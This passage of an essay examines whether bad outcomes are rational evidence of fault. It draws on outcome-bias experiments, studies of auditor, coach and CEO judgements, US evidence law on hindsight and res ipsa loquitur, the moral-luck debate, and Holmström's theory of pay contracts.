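Evaluators who began at 50% gave about the right weight to failure but too little weight to success. They would also fail the consistency test, because their belief after the result would average 48%, not the 50% they started with. Those who began at 80% were too harsh after a failure, because they gave too little weight to their reasons for trusting the decision maker. Those who began at 20% were too lenient after a failure and too impressed by a success. So the same people can overreact or underreact, depending on what they thought beforehand.

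These estimates leave out about a quarter of the participants, who either never changed their answers or often changed them in the wrong direction. Including these participants makes people look less responsive to results.

The lack of credit for success came from participants who made the selfish choice when it was their turn to invest. Their γ after a success was 0.698, compared with 0.957 for those who made the generous choice. The selfish participants seem to have assumed that others would behave as they did, even after allowing for what they had said beforehand. In a second experiment, 198 evaluators never took the decision maker's role. Those who said they would have chosen selfishly also gave success less credit, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

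These participants knew both success rates, and the experimenters never asked them to ignore the result, so a defender can't say that they suspected hidden facts. A defender could more reasonably reply that they were judging generosity. People may have firmer assumptions about how selfish others are than about how well a surgeon reasons, so the lack of credit for success might not carry over to judgments of surgeons.

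### Judging auditors too gently

Auditors check a company's accounts, and if the company later collapses, people must judge whether the audit was negligent. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, point out that a bad outcome generally should make people judge the auditor more harshly. Earlier researchers had often treated any such effect as a bias to reduce. Peecher and Piercey used each person's prior beliefs to calculate how probable negligence should seem after the bad outcome, then compared this with how probable the person said it was.

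Peecher and Piercey found that people overreacted to results when the calculated probability of negligence was fairly low and underreacted when it was fairly high. They call the underreaction "reverse outcome bias". They had predicted this pattern from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The pattern appeared in both realistic and abstract cases.

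*Judging Auditor Negligence* (Grenier, Peecher and Piercey, 2007) puts the line between overreaction and underreaction at about 40%. Evaluators were too harsh on auditors who were probably careful and too lenient with those who were probably negligent. The Melbourne estimates show a similar pattern. After a failure, an evaluator who began with 80% confidence in the decision maker should have thought it 43% likely that he had been selfish, but would have said 52%. One who began at 20% should have thought it 92% likely, but would have said 88%. In that experiment the line falls at about 73%, so the 40% figure does not apply generally.

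Comparing people with their own stated beliefs answers the objection that the experimenter has imposed the wrong prior, but people state probabilities imprecisely. If someone carelessly gives a prior that is far too low, the probability calculated from it will also be too low, and her more considered final answer will look like an overreaction. If her prior is too high, she will seem to have underreacted. Random error could therefore produce part of the pattern without any bias.

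Grenier and colleagues' practical conclusion holds despite this doubt. Most of the methods that researchers had proposed for correcting judgements of auditors make people rely less on the outcome. This improved judgements when negligence was unlikely but worsened them when it was likely. Grenier and colleagues also designed a method that reduced errors in both cases, provided that evaluators used it early in forming their judgement.

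### Narrow losses and lucky goals

Professional sport shows how experienced people with a great deal at stake respond to results, including very close ones. A basketball team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one, so a coach should learn almost the same from either result. Lefgren, Platt and Price found that professional coaches were more likely to change their line-up after a loss than after a win, even when the margin was narrow. Brownback and Kuhn cite this finding as evidence that coaches adjust too much to the result compared with other information about performance.

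*Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Gauriot and Page that compared football shots that went in off the post with shots from similar distances that bounced out. Players whose shots went in got more playing time in the next match and were more likely to start it.

Coaches watch the whole match, so a lack of information is a weak defence for relying on the result. But a coach may consider more than past performance when choosing a team. A player who has just scored may be more confident, and a coach who changes nothing after a defeat may have to explain himself to the owners. These study designs therefore can't establish that coaches thought the result revealed much about skill, even though they make it unlikely that it did.

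### Sacking the unlucky manager

Jedelhauser and colleagues studied clubs' decisions to dismiss their coaches, using 149 dismissals over five seasons in the top leagues of England, Spain, Italy, France and Germany. They measured a club's luck by counting the important players its opponents so far that season had been missing through injury, then subtracting the league median. A coach has no influence over his opponents' injuries, but his team wins more points when its opponents are missing players.

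An increase in luck of one standard deviation reduced the chance of dismissal after a given match by 0.28 percentage points, or 28% of the average rate of about 1%. When they separated bad luck from good, only bad luck had a clear effect. They write that a one standard deviation increase in bad luck raised the chance of dismissal by about 52%, but this appears to be an arithmetic error. Their estimate of 0.00437, multiplied by the standard deviation of 0.826 and divided by the average rate of 0.01, gives 36%.

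A board that judged coaches only by results would dismiss unlucky ones more often, even if it interpreted everything it knew correctly. But injuries to leading players are public, so a board could easily take them into account, which counts against this explanation. So does the finding that boards were slower to dismiss coaches who had faced weaker opposition, because the main estimates control for the club's share of wins. If two coaches have won equally often, the one who faced weaker opposition has done less well, and an informed board should be quicker to dismiss him. However, the share of wins treats a draw as a defeat and ignores the margin of victory, so luck may still have improved results in ways this control misses.

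Bad luck mattered most when a club was doing worse than the previous season or was in danger of relegation to a lower league. Jedelhauser and colleagues argue that pressure distracts boards and makes them think less carefully. A model in *Dust in the Wind* (Van Ours, 2026) suggests another explanation. Suppose managers' ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a club will earn nothing this season unless its manager's ability is at least 0.6. The present manager's ability is 0.55, so keeping him guarantees failure. A replacement's ability will be 0.5 on average, but there is a 40% chance that it will be at least 0.6. The club should replace the present manager even though he is better than the average candidate.

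A club doesn't get back the points it loses through bad luck, so it may need a better manager to escape relegation than it would have otherwise. The board could then have a good reason to gamble on a new manager even if it thinks no less of the current one. Dismissals by clubs near the bottom of the table are therefore especially weak evidence of what boards think of their managers.

Van Ours also compared two measures of disappointment over seven seasons of the top Dutch league, in which clubs replaced 31 managers during the season. One measure is how far a team's points fell short of what bookmakers' odds implied. The other replaces actual points with the points the team's *expected goals* would have earned. Expected goals weight each shot by how often similar shots go in, so they depend less on luck than the score does. The two measures were equally important in predicting replacements.

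If boards wanted only to assess the manager, they should probably have given expected goals more weight, because earlier research that van Ours cites found that expected goals predict future results better than actual goals do. Boards could still learn something from actual goals, since expected goals ignore how good the particular striker or goalkeeper is. Actual results also matter to a board because the club needs points, however well it has played.

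Van Ours found that results improved after a club replaced its manager, but that they improved just as much in seasons when the same club had done equally badly and kept its manager. An earlier study, *The performance effects of wise and unwise managerial dismissals* (Flepp and Franck, 2020), used expected goals to distinguish dismissals after poor play from dismissals after bad luck. Clubs made both kinds, and those that dismissed a coach after poor play did better afterwards. This suggests that boards could benefit from considering how the team played as well as its results, though 31 Dutch replacements are too few to settle whether changing managers ever helps in the Netherlands.

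Company boards can get better information than football supporters and have longer to think, but they still seem to react to luck. Many people compare a company's return with that of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and a firm that just beats the index is hardly better run than one that just misses it. Because dismissals are rare, comparing their rates just above and just below that line requires many firms. *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a dataset of about 28,000 company-years in which boards forced out 2.9% of chief executives a year.

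In *Struck by Luck*, Flepp and Meier (2024) used this kind of comparison and found that boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive when luck made performance look better. The effect was weaker where directors had more experience, as one would expect if boards were mistaking luck for ability and learning not to. It was stronger where misinformed institutional investors put pressure on the board. Some of those directors may have judged the chief executive correctly and dismissed him anyway because their shareholders had misjudged him.

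## Is a bad result evidence of fault, in law and in ordinary blame?

A company's directors can interpret a bad year however they like, but at a trial the judge must first decide whether the jury may hear about the result.

In December 1979 Willie Berry, a police officer in Joliet, Illinois, stopped a car because he thought the passenger had just robbed a shop. He had to order the two men in the car three times to raise their hands. As Berry approached with his gun raised, the driver, Ronald Sherrod, moved a hand towards his coat. Berry shot and killed him, and a search found no weapon.

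Sherrod's father sued for excessive force, and the case depended on whether an officer in Berry's position could reasonably have believed he was in danger. The trial judge let the jury hear that Sherrod was unarmed, and the jury awarded about $1.6 million. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, then voted eight to three to order a new trial. Judge Coffey's majority opinion in *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988) held that jurors must consider only what the officer knew when he fired. Coffey wrote that if they also knew there was no gun, they "would possess more information than the officer possessed".

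But the jurors also had less information than Berry, because they had not seen Sherrod's hand move. Witnesses gave conflicting accounts of the movement, and some contradicted what they had said earlier. Judge Cummings, dissenting from Coffey's opinion, argued that the lack of a gun made some of these accounts more probable than others. The lack of a gun also made it less likely that Berry had really thought he was in danger. Jurors can draw both inferences without blaming Berry for failing to see inside the coat.

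Suppose a juror thinks it equally likely that Sherrod's hand darted into his coat, as Berry said, or moved slowly, and that 40% of drivers who make the quick movement are armed, compared with 10% of those who make the slow one. The probability of finding no gun is then 60% if the movement was quick and 90% if it was slow, so finding none lowers the probability of a quick movement from 50% to 40%. Finding a gun would have raised it to 80%, which would have helped Berry more than the absence of a gun hurts him. On these figures, the missing gun is relevant but fairly weak evidence against his account.

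Coffey allowed an exception for evidence that contradicts the officer. If an officer says he saw a shiny metal object in a suspect's hand, the jury may hear that the suspect had no gun or knife. But a man can reach quickly for an empty pocket, so the empty pocket doesn't contradict Berry. Cummings replied that evidence can weaken a witness's story without contradicting it. An officer who claims to have seen a gun may sincerely have thought he saw one, so the absence of a gun only makes his account less probable. It makes Berry's account less probable too. Cummings was right, because evidence with a likelihood ratio above zero can still count against a story.

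The court split seven to four on whether the missing gun was relevant. Judges Ripple and Flaum agreed with Cummings and his one co-signatory that it was, but Ripple voted for a new trial because of faulty jury instructions. Flaum thought the evidence was so likely to stir the jurors' emotions that the trial judge should have excluded it. He voted to uphold the verdict only because Berry's lawyers had not objected on that ground.

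### What later courts have done

Most courts have followed the majority, according to *Hindsight Evidence*, but some federal judges have resisted. In a Philadelphia case, one officer said the plaintiff had thrust out a shiny object, and another said he had not. The object turned out to be a mobile phone. The judge let the jury hear that there was no weapon because that fact was relevant to which officer to believe and whether someone could mistake a phone for a gun.

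American courts take almost the opposite approach when an ordinary citizen kills someone and claims self-defence. For over a century they have let juries hear that the victim was unarmed, even though the question is again what the killer reasonably believed. In 1950 a federal court in Washington applied the same reasoning in a defendant's favour, allowing evidence that the dead man had an open penknife in his pocket. The defendant hadn't seen the knife, but a man with an open knife is more likely to have behaved like an attacker. Wittlin suspects that judges exclude such evidence in police cases because the law favours deference to officers. Deference may be a good reason to require strong proof against an officer, but it doesn't affect whether a missing gun makes his story less likely.

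The Seventh Circuit has since let the actual facts matter in a somewhat different case, *Weinmann v. McClone*, in which an officer thought a man was pointing a gun in a threatening direction. According to Prison Legal News' *Seventh Circuit*, the court held that where the gun really pointed would determine whether the officer's perception was reasonable, so the case could not end without a trial. This is compatible with *Sherrod*, because the officer could see the gun and Berry could not see into the coat. Open Casebook's *Sherrod v. Berry*, a page for an autumn 2026 evidence course, still uses the case to illustrate how much discretion judges have over relevance.

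In 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled on a related question in a case about a Texas officer, Roberto Felix, who jumped onto the doorsill of Ashtian Barnes's car during a traffic stop and shot him. *Excessive Force*, a commentary in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the lower court considered only the moment of danger and so disregarded Felix's decision to jump onto the car. SCOTUSblog's *Barnes v. Felix* records that the justices unanimously rejected this approach. Justice Kagan's opinion in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) requires courts to consider the "totality of the circumstances". As quoted by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, she wrote that a court can't do that "if it has put on chronological blinders".

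The ruling in *Barnes* concerns what happened before the shot, not what the police discovered afterwards, so the phrase doesn't undermine *Sherrod* or change the argument about the missing gun. The ruling could still help families like Sherrod's. Cummings had complained that Berry broke with proper procedure by confronting the car head-on instead of staying behind the open doors of his own car and ordering the men out. Under *Barnes*, a court can't ignore such events simply because they came earlier, although the justices left open whether an officer's own part in creating a danger counts against him.

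### Relevant first, then not too prejudicial

American federal courts use two steps to decide what evidence a jury may hear. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Under Rule 403, a judge may still exclude it if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its *probative value*, meaning its strength as proof.

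Wittlin uses the likelihood ratio to test whether a result is relevant, comparing how probable the result is under each side's story rather than under a sound and an unsound decision. Some legal scholars doubt that jurors reason with probabilities and think jurors look for the story that best explains the evidence. Wittlin argues that results are relevant on that view too, since a careless examination explains a patient's death better than a careful one does.

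However, the result must bear on a fact, and some of what jurors decide is not a fact in this sense. In one of her examples, a father who manages his children's money takes half of it to a casino and bets it all on black. Everyone knows that he had a 52.6% chance of losing. The jurors only have to decide whether that was a prudent risk to take with children's money, and the result of the spin doesn't help them decide. Similarly, a patient's death can't show whether his doctor should have chosen a $1,000,000 treatment with a 25% chance of saving him over a $50,000 treatment with a 15% chance.

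The question of what a reasonable person would have noticed falls between these. Wittlin thinks the result can't help jurors if they set that standard themselves from everyday experience. But they may be unable to judge what a trained surgeon would have seen in a scan, and courts already let expert witnesses tell them. In such cases, a bad result is some evidence that the surgeon fell below the profession's standard. Wittlin's distinction is sensible, but jurors may also be unsure what an ordinary driver would have noticed on a dark road, and they could then learn something from an accident too.

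Under the second rule, a result loses value when better evidence is available. A video of the shooting might show Sherrod's hand clearly enough to make the empty coat unimportant. Wittlin advises judges to ask whether telling the jury the result would make a wrong verdict more or less likely. In a close case, a judge should usually admit a result strong enough to change the votes of most rational jurors, and exclude a weak one that would change votes only through bias. If the rest of the evidence points overwhelmingly one way, the result will probably not change the verdict, so admitting it does little harm.

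A judge can't measure any of this precisely, but the two steps separate two objections to telling jurors that no gun was found. The majority in *Sherrod* thought this fact proves nothing, while Flaum thought jurors would make too much of it. Flaum's objection is the better argument for excluding the evidence.

### Accidents that speak for themselves

Courts have long allowed some results to prove fault almost on their own. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He couldn't show what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that barrels don't fall out of warehouses without negligence, and that the owner would have to explain the fall. Lawyers call the doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". American courts have applied it to surgical sponges left inside patients, cars that run off empty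 roads and livestock that escape onto public streets.

Wittlin quotes a modern statement of the doctrine from a standard summary of American tort law. It requires "a type of accident that ordinarily happens as a result of the negligence" of people in the defendant's position. This is easily confused with an accident that seldom happens without negligence. In an invented example, surgeons perform 100,000 operations, and their teams are negligent in 1,000 of them. Negligent teams leave a sponge behind in one operation in 50, and careful teams in one in 99,000. That makes 20 sponges left after negligence and one after proper care, so when a sponge is left behind, the probability of negligence is about 95%.

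Suppose a complication follows 1% of negligent operations and only 0.1% of careful ones, making it ten times as likely after negligence. If 1,000 operations are negligent and 99,000 are careful, it will follow 10 negligent operations and 99 careful ones, so a patient who suffers it has only a 9% chance of having had a negligent team. When negligence is rare, an accident must be far more likely after negligence than after care before the accident alone makes negligence probable.

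The severity of the harm is often a poor guide to fault. Wittlin points out that a sponge left inside a patient may cause only discomfort, yet it is better evidence of malpractice than a fatal heart attack, which can easily follow good surgery. Severity is better evidence where worse conduct tends to do worse harm. In her example of a supposedly safe investment, a 2% loss is little evidence against the adviser who recommended it, while a 99% loss may mean fraud.

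Wittlin says courts would have much less need for a separate doctrine if they treated results as ordinary evidence. They would still need it to excuse the injured person from identifying a specific negligent act, which ordinary evidence can't do. She also finds a practical benefit in the doctrine's history. It arose when an injured person had no right to see the defendant's records before trial, and it pressed defendants to produce what they knew. A surgeon facing a jury that has heard about the sponge has a strong reason to bring the operating notes. Admitting the result may therefore lead defendants to produce enough other evidence that the jury no longer needs the result.

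### What harm does to the starting odds

Nobody can sue for negligence without having suffered harm, so the presence of harm can't help jurors tell a strong case from a weak one. Wittlin argues that it is still informative, because it separates the conduct that reaches court from everything else people do.

Suppose that 2% of a million lane changes on a motorway are careless, and that careless ones cause a collision once in 1,000 times and careful ones once in 20,000. There will be 20 collisions after careless lane changes and 49 after careful ones. A juror who knows only that a driver changed lanes should think it 2% likely that he was careless, but 29% likely once she hears that he hit another car, since 20 of the 69 collisions followed careless lane changes.

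Legal scholars disagree about what odds a juror should start with. Richard Posner, a legal economist and one of the eleven judges in *Sherrod*, and the law professor Edward Cheng have argued that an unbiased juror should start a civil case at even odds. Richard Friedman, another law professor, objects that even odds contradict the presumption of innocence in criminal trials. He would start with the probability that a random passer-by had committed such a crime. Wittlin extends his approach to civil cases, where the juror would start with the rate of carelessness in the population and then adjust it in light of the harm.

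Her method gives 29% in the motorway case. Starting at even odds is dangerous if the juror then counts the collision as evidence, though even odds have some appeal as a symbol of fairness. The collision is 20 times as likely after a careless lane change as after a careful one, so counting it would raise the juror's estimate of the probability of carelessness from 50% to 95%. Anyone who starts at even odds has to treat the harm as already included. The same goes for a juror who starts from the proportion of defendants in such suits who turn out to have been careless, since all those defendants had caused harm too.

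Sometimes another institution has already taken the outcome into account. An invention somebody has made is more likely to have been obvious than one nobody has thought of. But by the time a patent case reaches court, the patent office has already screened out inventions it considered obvious. Wittlin therefore thinks that examiners should take the fact of invention into account and that judges are right to steer jurors away from it.

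### The flooded bakery

Judges worry about prejudice partly because of experiments on people acting as jurors. In one of the best known, reported in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a 30-minute recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice, debris or a loose boat could block the river under the bridge and cause a flood unless an operator was there to raise it. Employing one through the winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage.

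The figures come from a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. In Duluth, the precaution was worth taking if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before the first winter and decided whether to hire an operator. Others heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision. A third group heard the trial too, but was also told to think about how events could have turned out differently.

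| | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|
| Before the winter | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with the added instructions | 14 of 25 (56%) |

So three quarters of the students at the meeting would have made the decision that a majority of those at the trial called negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski conclude that people who take reasonable precautions may be unable to defend their choices once somebody sues. They acknowledge that the students judging in advance might be the ones who were wrong, if people tend to think that what has not happened never will.

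Sanchirico complains that the study's instructions don't make clear whether students should say what they themselves would have thought or what the city should have known. Sanchirico adds that students who were judging the city could reasonably suppose it knew more than they did about what might get stuck under its bridge.

A rational juror in this experiment could change her view substantially after learning of a flood. She might start out thinking it 70% likely that the yearly chance of a flood is 5%, and 30% likely that it is 15%. Her average is 8%, so at the planning meeting she votes against hiring an operator. After a flood in the first winter, Bayes' rule makes the 15% figure 56% likely and raises her average to 10.6%. If the city knew the right figure, she should now think it more likely than not that the city knew an operator was worth the money. The added instructions would not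 have changed her mind, because she has already considered how often there would be no flood under each figure.

But the city probably didn't know. It had finished the bridge the previous May and had never operated it through a winter, and its officials disagreed in front of the students about how great the danger was. Sanchirico concedes that the city may have known no more than anyone else about a winter thaw. So some of the jump from 24% to 58% is probably bias, but the experiment can't show how much.

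Mark Kelman, David Fallas and Hilary Folger had raised a similar complaint in *Decomposing Hindsight Bias* (1998). As Wittlin explains, they separated three changes that learning a result can cause. People may raise their estimate of how likely the event had really been, of how likely they would have thought it beforehand, or of how far others should have foreseen it. Wittlin, like Sanchirico, thinks only the second is always an error. An experiment that measures only the verdict can't distinguish the three. When Kelman and colleagues gave people gambles with easily calculated odds, learning the result didn't change how probable people thought it had been.

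They also suspected that some participants reject the rule that only foresight matters. A student might think that a city whose bridge floods a bakery ought to pay, whether or not anyone could have predicted the flood. Kamin and Rachlinski asked whether the city should pay for the damage. After accounting for the students' verdicts, the three groups' answers didn't differ significantly. This is slight evidence against the suspicion, but 76 students are too few to rule it out.

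Kelman and colleagues could be too strict themselves. They say that if a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the dry day should not affect anyone's view of whether his forecast was reasonable. Wittlin replies that this is true only if the evaluator knows that the weather defied everything meteorologists understood. Otherwise, the dry day should lower the evaluator's confidence in him. If the evaluator starts out 70% confident that he is a good forecaster, and it stays dry on 20% of the days when a good forecaster says 80% and on 40% of the days when a poor one does, one dry day should lower that confidence to 54%.

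### Judges who distrust hindsight

Judges may be somewhat less swayed than jurors by knowing the outcome, though the evidence is mixed. In the railway study that Hedden criticised, 33% of people judging in advance objected to running the train, while 67% of those who knew about the derailment called the company reckless. Among judges, the figures were 15% and 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a study of 900 judges, learning what a police search had uncovered did not change their rulings on whether the police had good enough grounds to search. But in another experiment, judges who learned how an appeal had ended overestimated how well they could have predicted the result.

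One proposed remedy is to have jurors decide fault before they hear about the injuries. When a federal court in Illinois experimented with such split trials, defendants won more than half of them, compared with about a third of ordinary trials, according to a study that Wittlin cites. That shows splitting the trial helps defendants, but not that it makes verdicts more accurate. Jurors in a split trial may avoid some bias, but they also lose any evidence the injuries could have provided about the defendant's conduct.

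Judges in securities fraud cases have turned their distrust of hindsight into a doctrine. Typically, a company announces bad news, its share price falls, and shareholders claim that the managers knew all along. In 1978 Judge Henry Friendly dismissed such a complaint as "fraud by hindsight". *Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004) examines whether judges were really correcting for hindsight bias in more than 300 later opinions that used the phrase.

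Gulati and colleagues concluded that judges were mostly using the doctrine to dispose of weak or troublesome cases early. Judges applied it mainly when reviewing the shareholders' opening complaint, the stage at which the result is most relevant because shareholders have not yet seen the company's records. Judges also trusted their own impressions of a case, as though they were immune to hindsight. Gulati and colleagues think the practice leaves courts poor at telling fraud from honest mistakes, though there may be good reasons to end such cases early.

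### The driver who hits a child

People face the same problem outside court when they blame somebody. Suppose two drivers glance at their phones on the same street. One gets home safely, and the other hits a child who has stepped into the road. Most people would blame the second driver more, but most also believe that nobody deserves more blame for something beyond their control, and neither driver controlled whether a child stepped into the road. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this a standard problem in 1976, under the name *moral luck*.

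One solution is that the accident changes what others have reason to believe about the driver, but not what he deserves. Norvin Richards defended this kind of view in *Luck and Desert* (1986), and Judith Jarvis Thomson (1989) and Brian Rosebury (1995) offered related accounts. Onlookers rarely know how careless a driver was. If 90 drivers look away for one second and 10 look away for five, and the longer glance is five times as likely to end in a collision, a driver who hits somebody has a 36% chance of being one of the ten. People who blame him more than a driver who got home safely may simply be judging that he was probably more careless.

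This explains a good deal of ordinary blame without a new moral principle. It also implies that the extra blame should disappear once everyone knows that the two drivers were equally careless. If cameras in both cars show the same two-second glance at the same speed on equally busy streets, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the collision is no further evidence about the second driver. If people still think he deserves more blame, the evidential account can't justify that judgment.

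Its defenders can say that any remaining blame is a mistake, and that people confuse it with things that do depend on the result. Only the second driver has a grieving family to face. Williams observed that even a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own will feel something about it that a bystander doesn't, and that we would think it strange if he felt nothing. A driver can owe an apology or compensation without being a worse person than someone who had better luck. This seems to me the most natural reading of the camera case, though philosophers who believe in moral luck would say that it explains away what they are trying to describe.

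In *Investigating the Neural and Cognitive Basis of Moral Luck*, Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe (2010) tested why people blame the unlucky. In one of their stories, a father leaves his small child beside a bath, believing that the child will stay put. If the child drowns, people blame him, but the drowning also means that his belief was false. To separate the effect of the false belief from that of the harm, the researchers included cases in which the belief was false and no harm followed. False beliefs affected blame more than bad results did. People thought a father whose belief proved false had had less reason to hold it, and blamed him for that.

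The evidential account would predict this, since a father usually knows his child better than a reader does. But this doesn't show that the readers adjusted by the right amount. A well-founded belief can still be false, and the inference is weaker in a story that gives the same reasons in every version than it is in real life.

In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery ran something close to the camera test. When they showed the same people a lucky and an unlucky version of a story together, the great majority judged the two characters equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. When different people read each version, they judged the unlucky character more harshly on every measure. They thought him more negligent, apparently because they thought the harm had been more probable.

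The comparison supports the evidential account as a description of how people think. Readers who can see that the carelessness was equal mostly blame equally, while readers who see only one story infer the carelessness partly from the harm. That inference can be inaccurate, because the two groups who each read one story had the same facts about what the character did, so at least one group must have misjudged the danger. Seeing the cases side by side may be why readers blame equally, since Baron and Hershey's students often rated the two versions of a medical case differently when they read them far apart.

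Kneer and Machery found that the result affected how much people wanted to punish a character much more than it affected their other judgements. Even when people compared the two characters directly, the result affected punishment more than blame.

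## If results are evidence, should pay and penalties depend on them?

Wanting to punish an unlucky person more than a lucky one who was equally careless isn't necessarily confused. People use penalties and pay to influence what others will do, as well as to judge what someone did, and a result can be useful for one of these purposes without being useful for the other.

Suppose an owner hires a manager to run a project and can't watch him work. If she wants to learn how careful he was, she should compare how likely the result was if he took care with how likely it was if he didn't. If she is writing his contract before he starts, she should ask how he will behave once he knows his pay depends on the result.

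### Paying for work that nobody sees

The economist Bengt Holmström gave the standard analysis of contracts that tie pay to results in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). A *principal*, such as the owner, pays an *agent*, such as the manager, to take an action the principal can't observe. The result depends partly on the action and partly on luck. The agent dislikes both effort and risk.

If the principal could see the agent's action, she could pay him a fixed salary on condition that he did the work. When she can't see it, a fixed salary gives him no reason to make an effort. Paying by results gives him one, but it also exposes him to bad luck, so he will want higher pay on average.

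Suppose a careful manager succeeds 80% of the time and a careless one 50%. His satisfaction from his pay is the square root of the amount in thousands of dollars, being careful costs him 3 units of satisfaction, and he could get 15 units in another job. If the owner could see him being careful, a salary of $324,000 would be enough, since √324 − 3 = 15. Because she can't, the cheapest contract that works pays him $400,000 after a success and $100,000 after a failure:

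Careful: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 − 3 = 15

Careless: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15

The manager gains nothing by being careless, and Holmstrom assumes that an agent who does equally well either way does what the principal prefers. His pay averages $340,000 if he is careful, which is $16,000 more than the owner would pay if she could watch him.

Holmstrom's general formula for the best contract is:

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ × f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

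The symbols mean the following:

- x is the result in money, s(x) is the agent's share of it, and x − s(x) is what the principal keeps.
- G′ and U′ are how much the principal and the agent would each value one more dollar.
- a is the agent's action, which is easiest to think of as effort.
- f(x, a) is the probability of the result x when the agent takes that action (or the probability density, if results vary continuously).
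- f_a(x, a) is the rate at which this probability changes as the agent works a little harder.
- λ is a constant that reflects how much satisfaction the agent must get from the job.
- μ is a constant that reflects how hard it is to motivate him. Holmstrom proves that it is above zero in his model.

Without the last term, the right-hand side would be the same for every result. The two of them would then share risk optimally, and a principal who didn't mind risk would pay a fixed salary. Compared with that arrangement, the last term raises pay for results that extra effort makes more likely and lowers it for results that extra effort makes less likely.

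The fraction f_a/f is closely related to the likelihood ratio. If the agent has only two possible actions, it becomes 1 minus the ratio of the result's probability without care to its probability with care. In the example this is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 for a success and 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5 for a failure, which is four times as far from zero. The manager's satisfaction from his pay changes in the same proportion. Compared with the 18 units a salary would give him, it is 8 units lower after a failure and 2 units higher after a success.

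The formula also explains why insurers charge drivers a fixed deductible, the part of a claim the driver pays. Suppose that driving carefully makes accidents less likely but doesn't affect how bad they are. Then the severity of an accident is no evidence of carelessness, as with the patient who fell out of bed. The ratio f_a/f is the same for a dented door and a wrecked car, so an insurer that doesn't mind risk should charge the same deductible for both.

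Under this formula, a better result doesn't always mean higher pay. If a 40% return suggests gambling and a 20% return suggests careful investment, an owner who wants to discourage gambling should pay less for the 40% return than for the 20% return. Holmstrom mentions that the best pay scheme can even have two peaks, with pay highest around two separate levels of results.

### Penalising someone who did nothing wrong

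Holmstrom describes f_a/f as a measure of how strongly one is inclined to infer from the result that the agent did not take the expected action. In a footnote he admits that this is "not quite accurate", because the principal knows the contract and the agent's preferences and can work out what a rational agent will do before she sees any result.

In the example, the owner is certain from the start that the manager will be careful. Neither success nor failure can change that, because both can happen to a careful manager. If the project fails, she learns nothing about his conduct but still pays him $300,000 less than if it had succeeded.

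For the contract to work, she has to apply the penalty, even though it seems unfair and she may be tempted to pay him in full because she knows he did his best. If a manager expected full pay regardless, he would earn $400,000 whatever happened, so he would save himself the trouble of being careful, and she could no longer be certain that he had been. Holmstrom suggests that firms keep even their unwritten promises about pay because they care about their reputation among workers.

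So it can make sense to tie pay to a result even when the evaluator learns nothing from it, but the result must still be the kind that could be evidence. If careful and careless managers succeeded equally often, f_a/f would be zero, and paying by results would add risk without giving the manager any reason to be careful. A result's usefulness in a pay scheme depends on how much it would change the beliefs of someone who didn't already know what the manager had done.

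Real owners are rarely this sure of how their managers will behave, and Holmstrom thinks that describing the problem as inference matches how people reason in practice. When a project fails, such an owner has a reason to apply the penalty she promised and some evidence that the manager was careless. She should consider these separately when she decides whether to employ him again, since a smaller bonus for a failed project doesn't imply that he decided badly.

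### When is another measure worth using?

The owner may be able to measure other things besides the project's success. Holmstrom's main theorem, now called the *informativeness principle*, gives the condition under which an extra measure y can make both sides better off. It can do so unless:

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

This equation holds when the action affects y only through the result x. Statisticians then call x a *sufficient statistic* for the action, meaning that someone who knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. For example, if the owner already knows that the project failed, a newspaper article reporting the failure gives her no reason to change the manager's pay.

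Any other measure is worth using, however noisy, as long as it costs nothing to obtain or write into the contract. Suppose the owner can order a poor audit that careful managers pass 60% of the time and careless ones 50%, regardless of whether the project succeeds. If she makes the manager's pay depend on both the audit and the project in the best way, the extra amount she pays because she can't watch him falls from $16,000 to about $14,300. The audit is worth having if it costs less than $1,700. If careful managers passed 90% of the time and careless ones 60%, the extra amount would fall to about $4,200.

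A measure can also be useful because it shows how much the result depended on luck. In one of Holmstrom's examples, an owner pays a repairman according to how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine may stop because of a part he maintains or a part outside his control. For the same running time, the owner should pay him more if the part outside his control failed. On Holmstrom's figures, such a failure never counts against the repairman, since it shows that the parts he maintains lasted at least that long. Similarly, if a natural disaster destroys a farm's whole crop, the landowner can't tell from the harvest how hard the farm workers worked, and shouldn't penalise them for the loss.

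Holmstrom points out that a principal can save money by investigating only when the result is bad. This is a partial defence of holding inquiries only after failures. Such inquiries can still discourage recklessness, because reckless people are more likely to face them.

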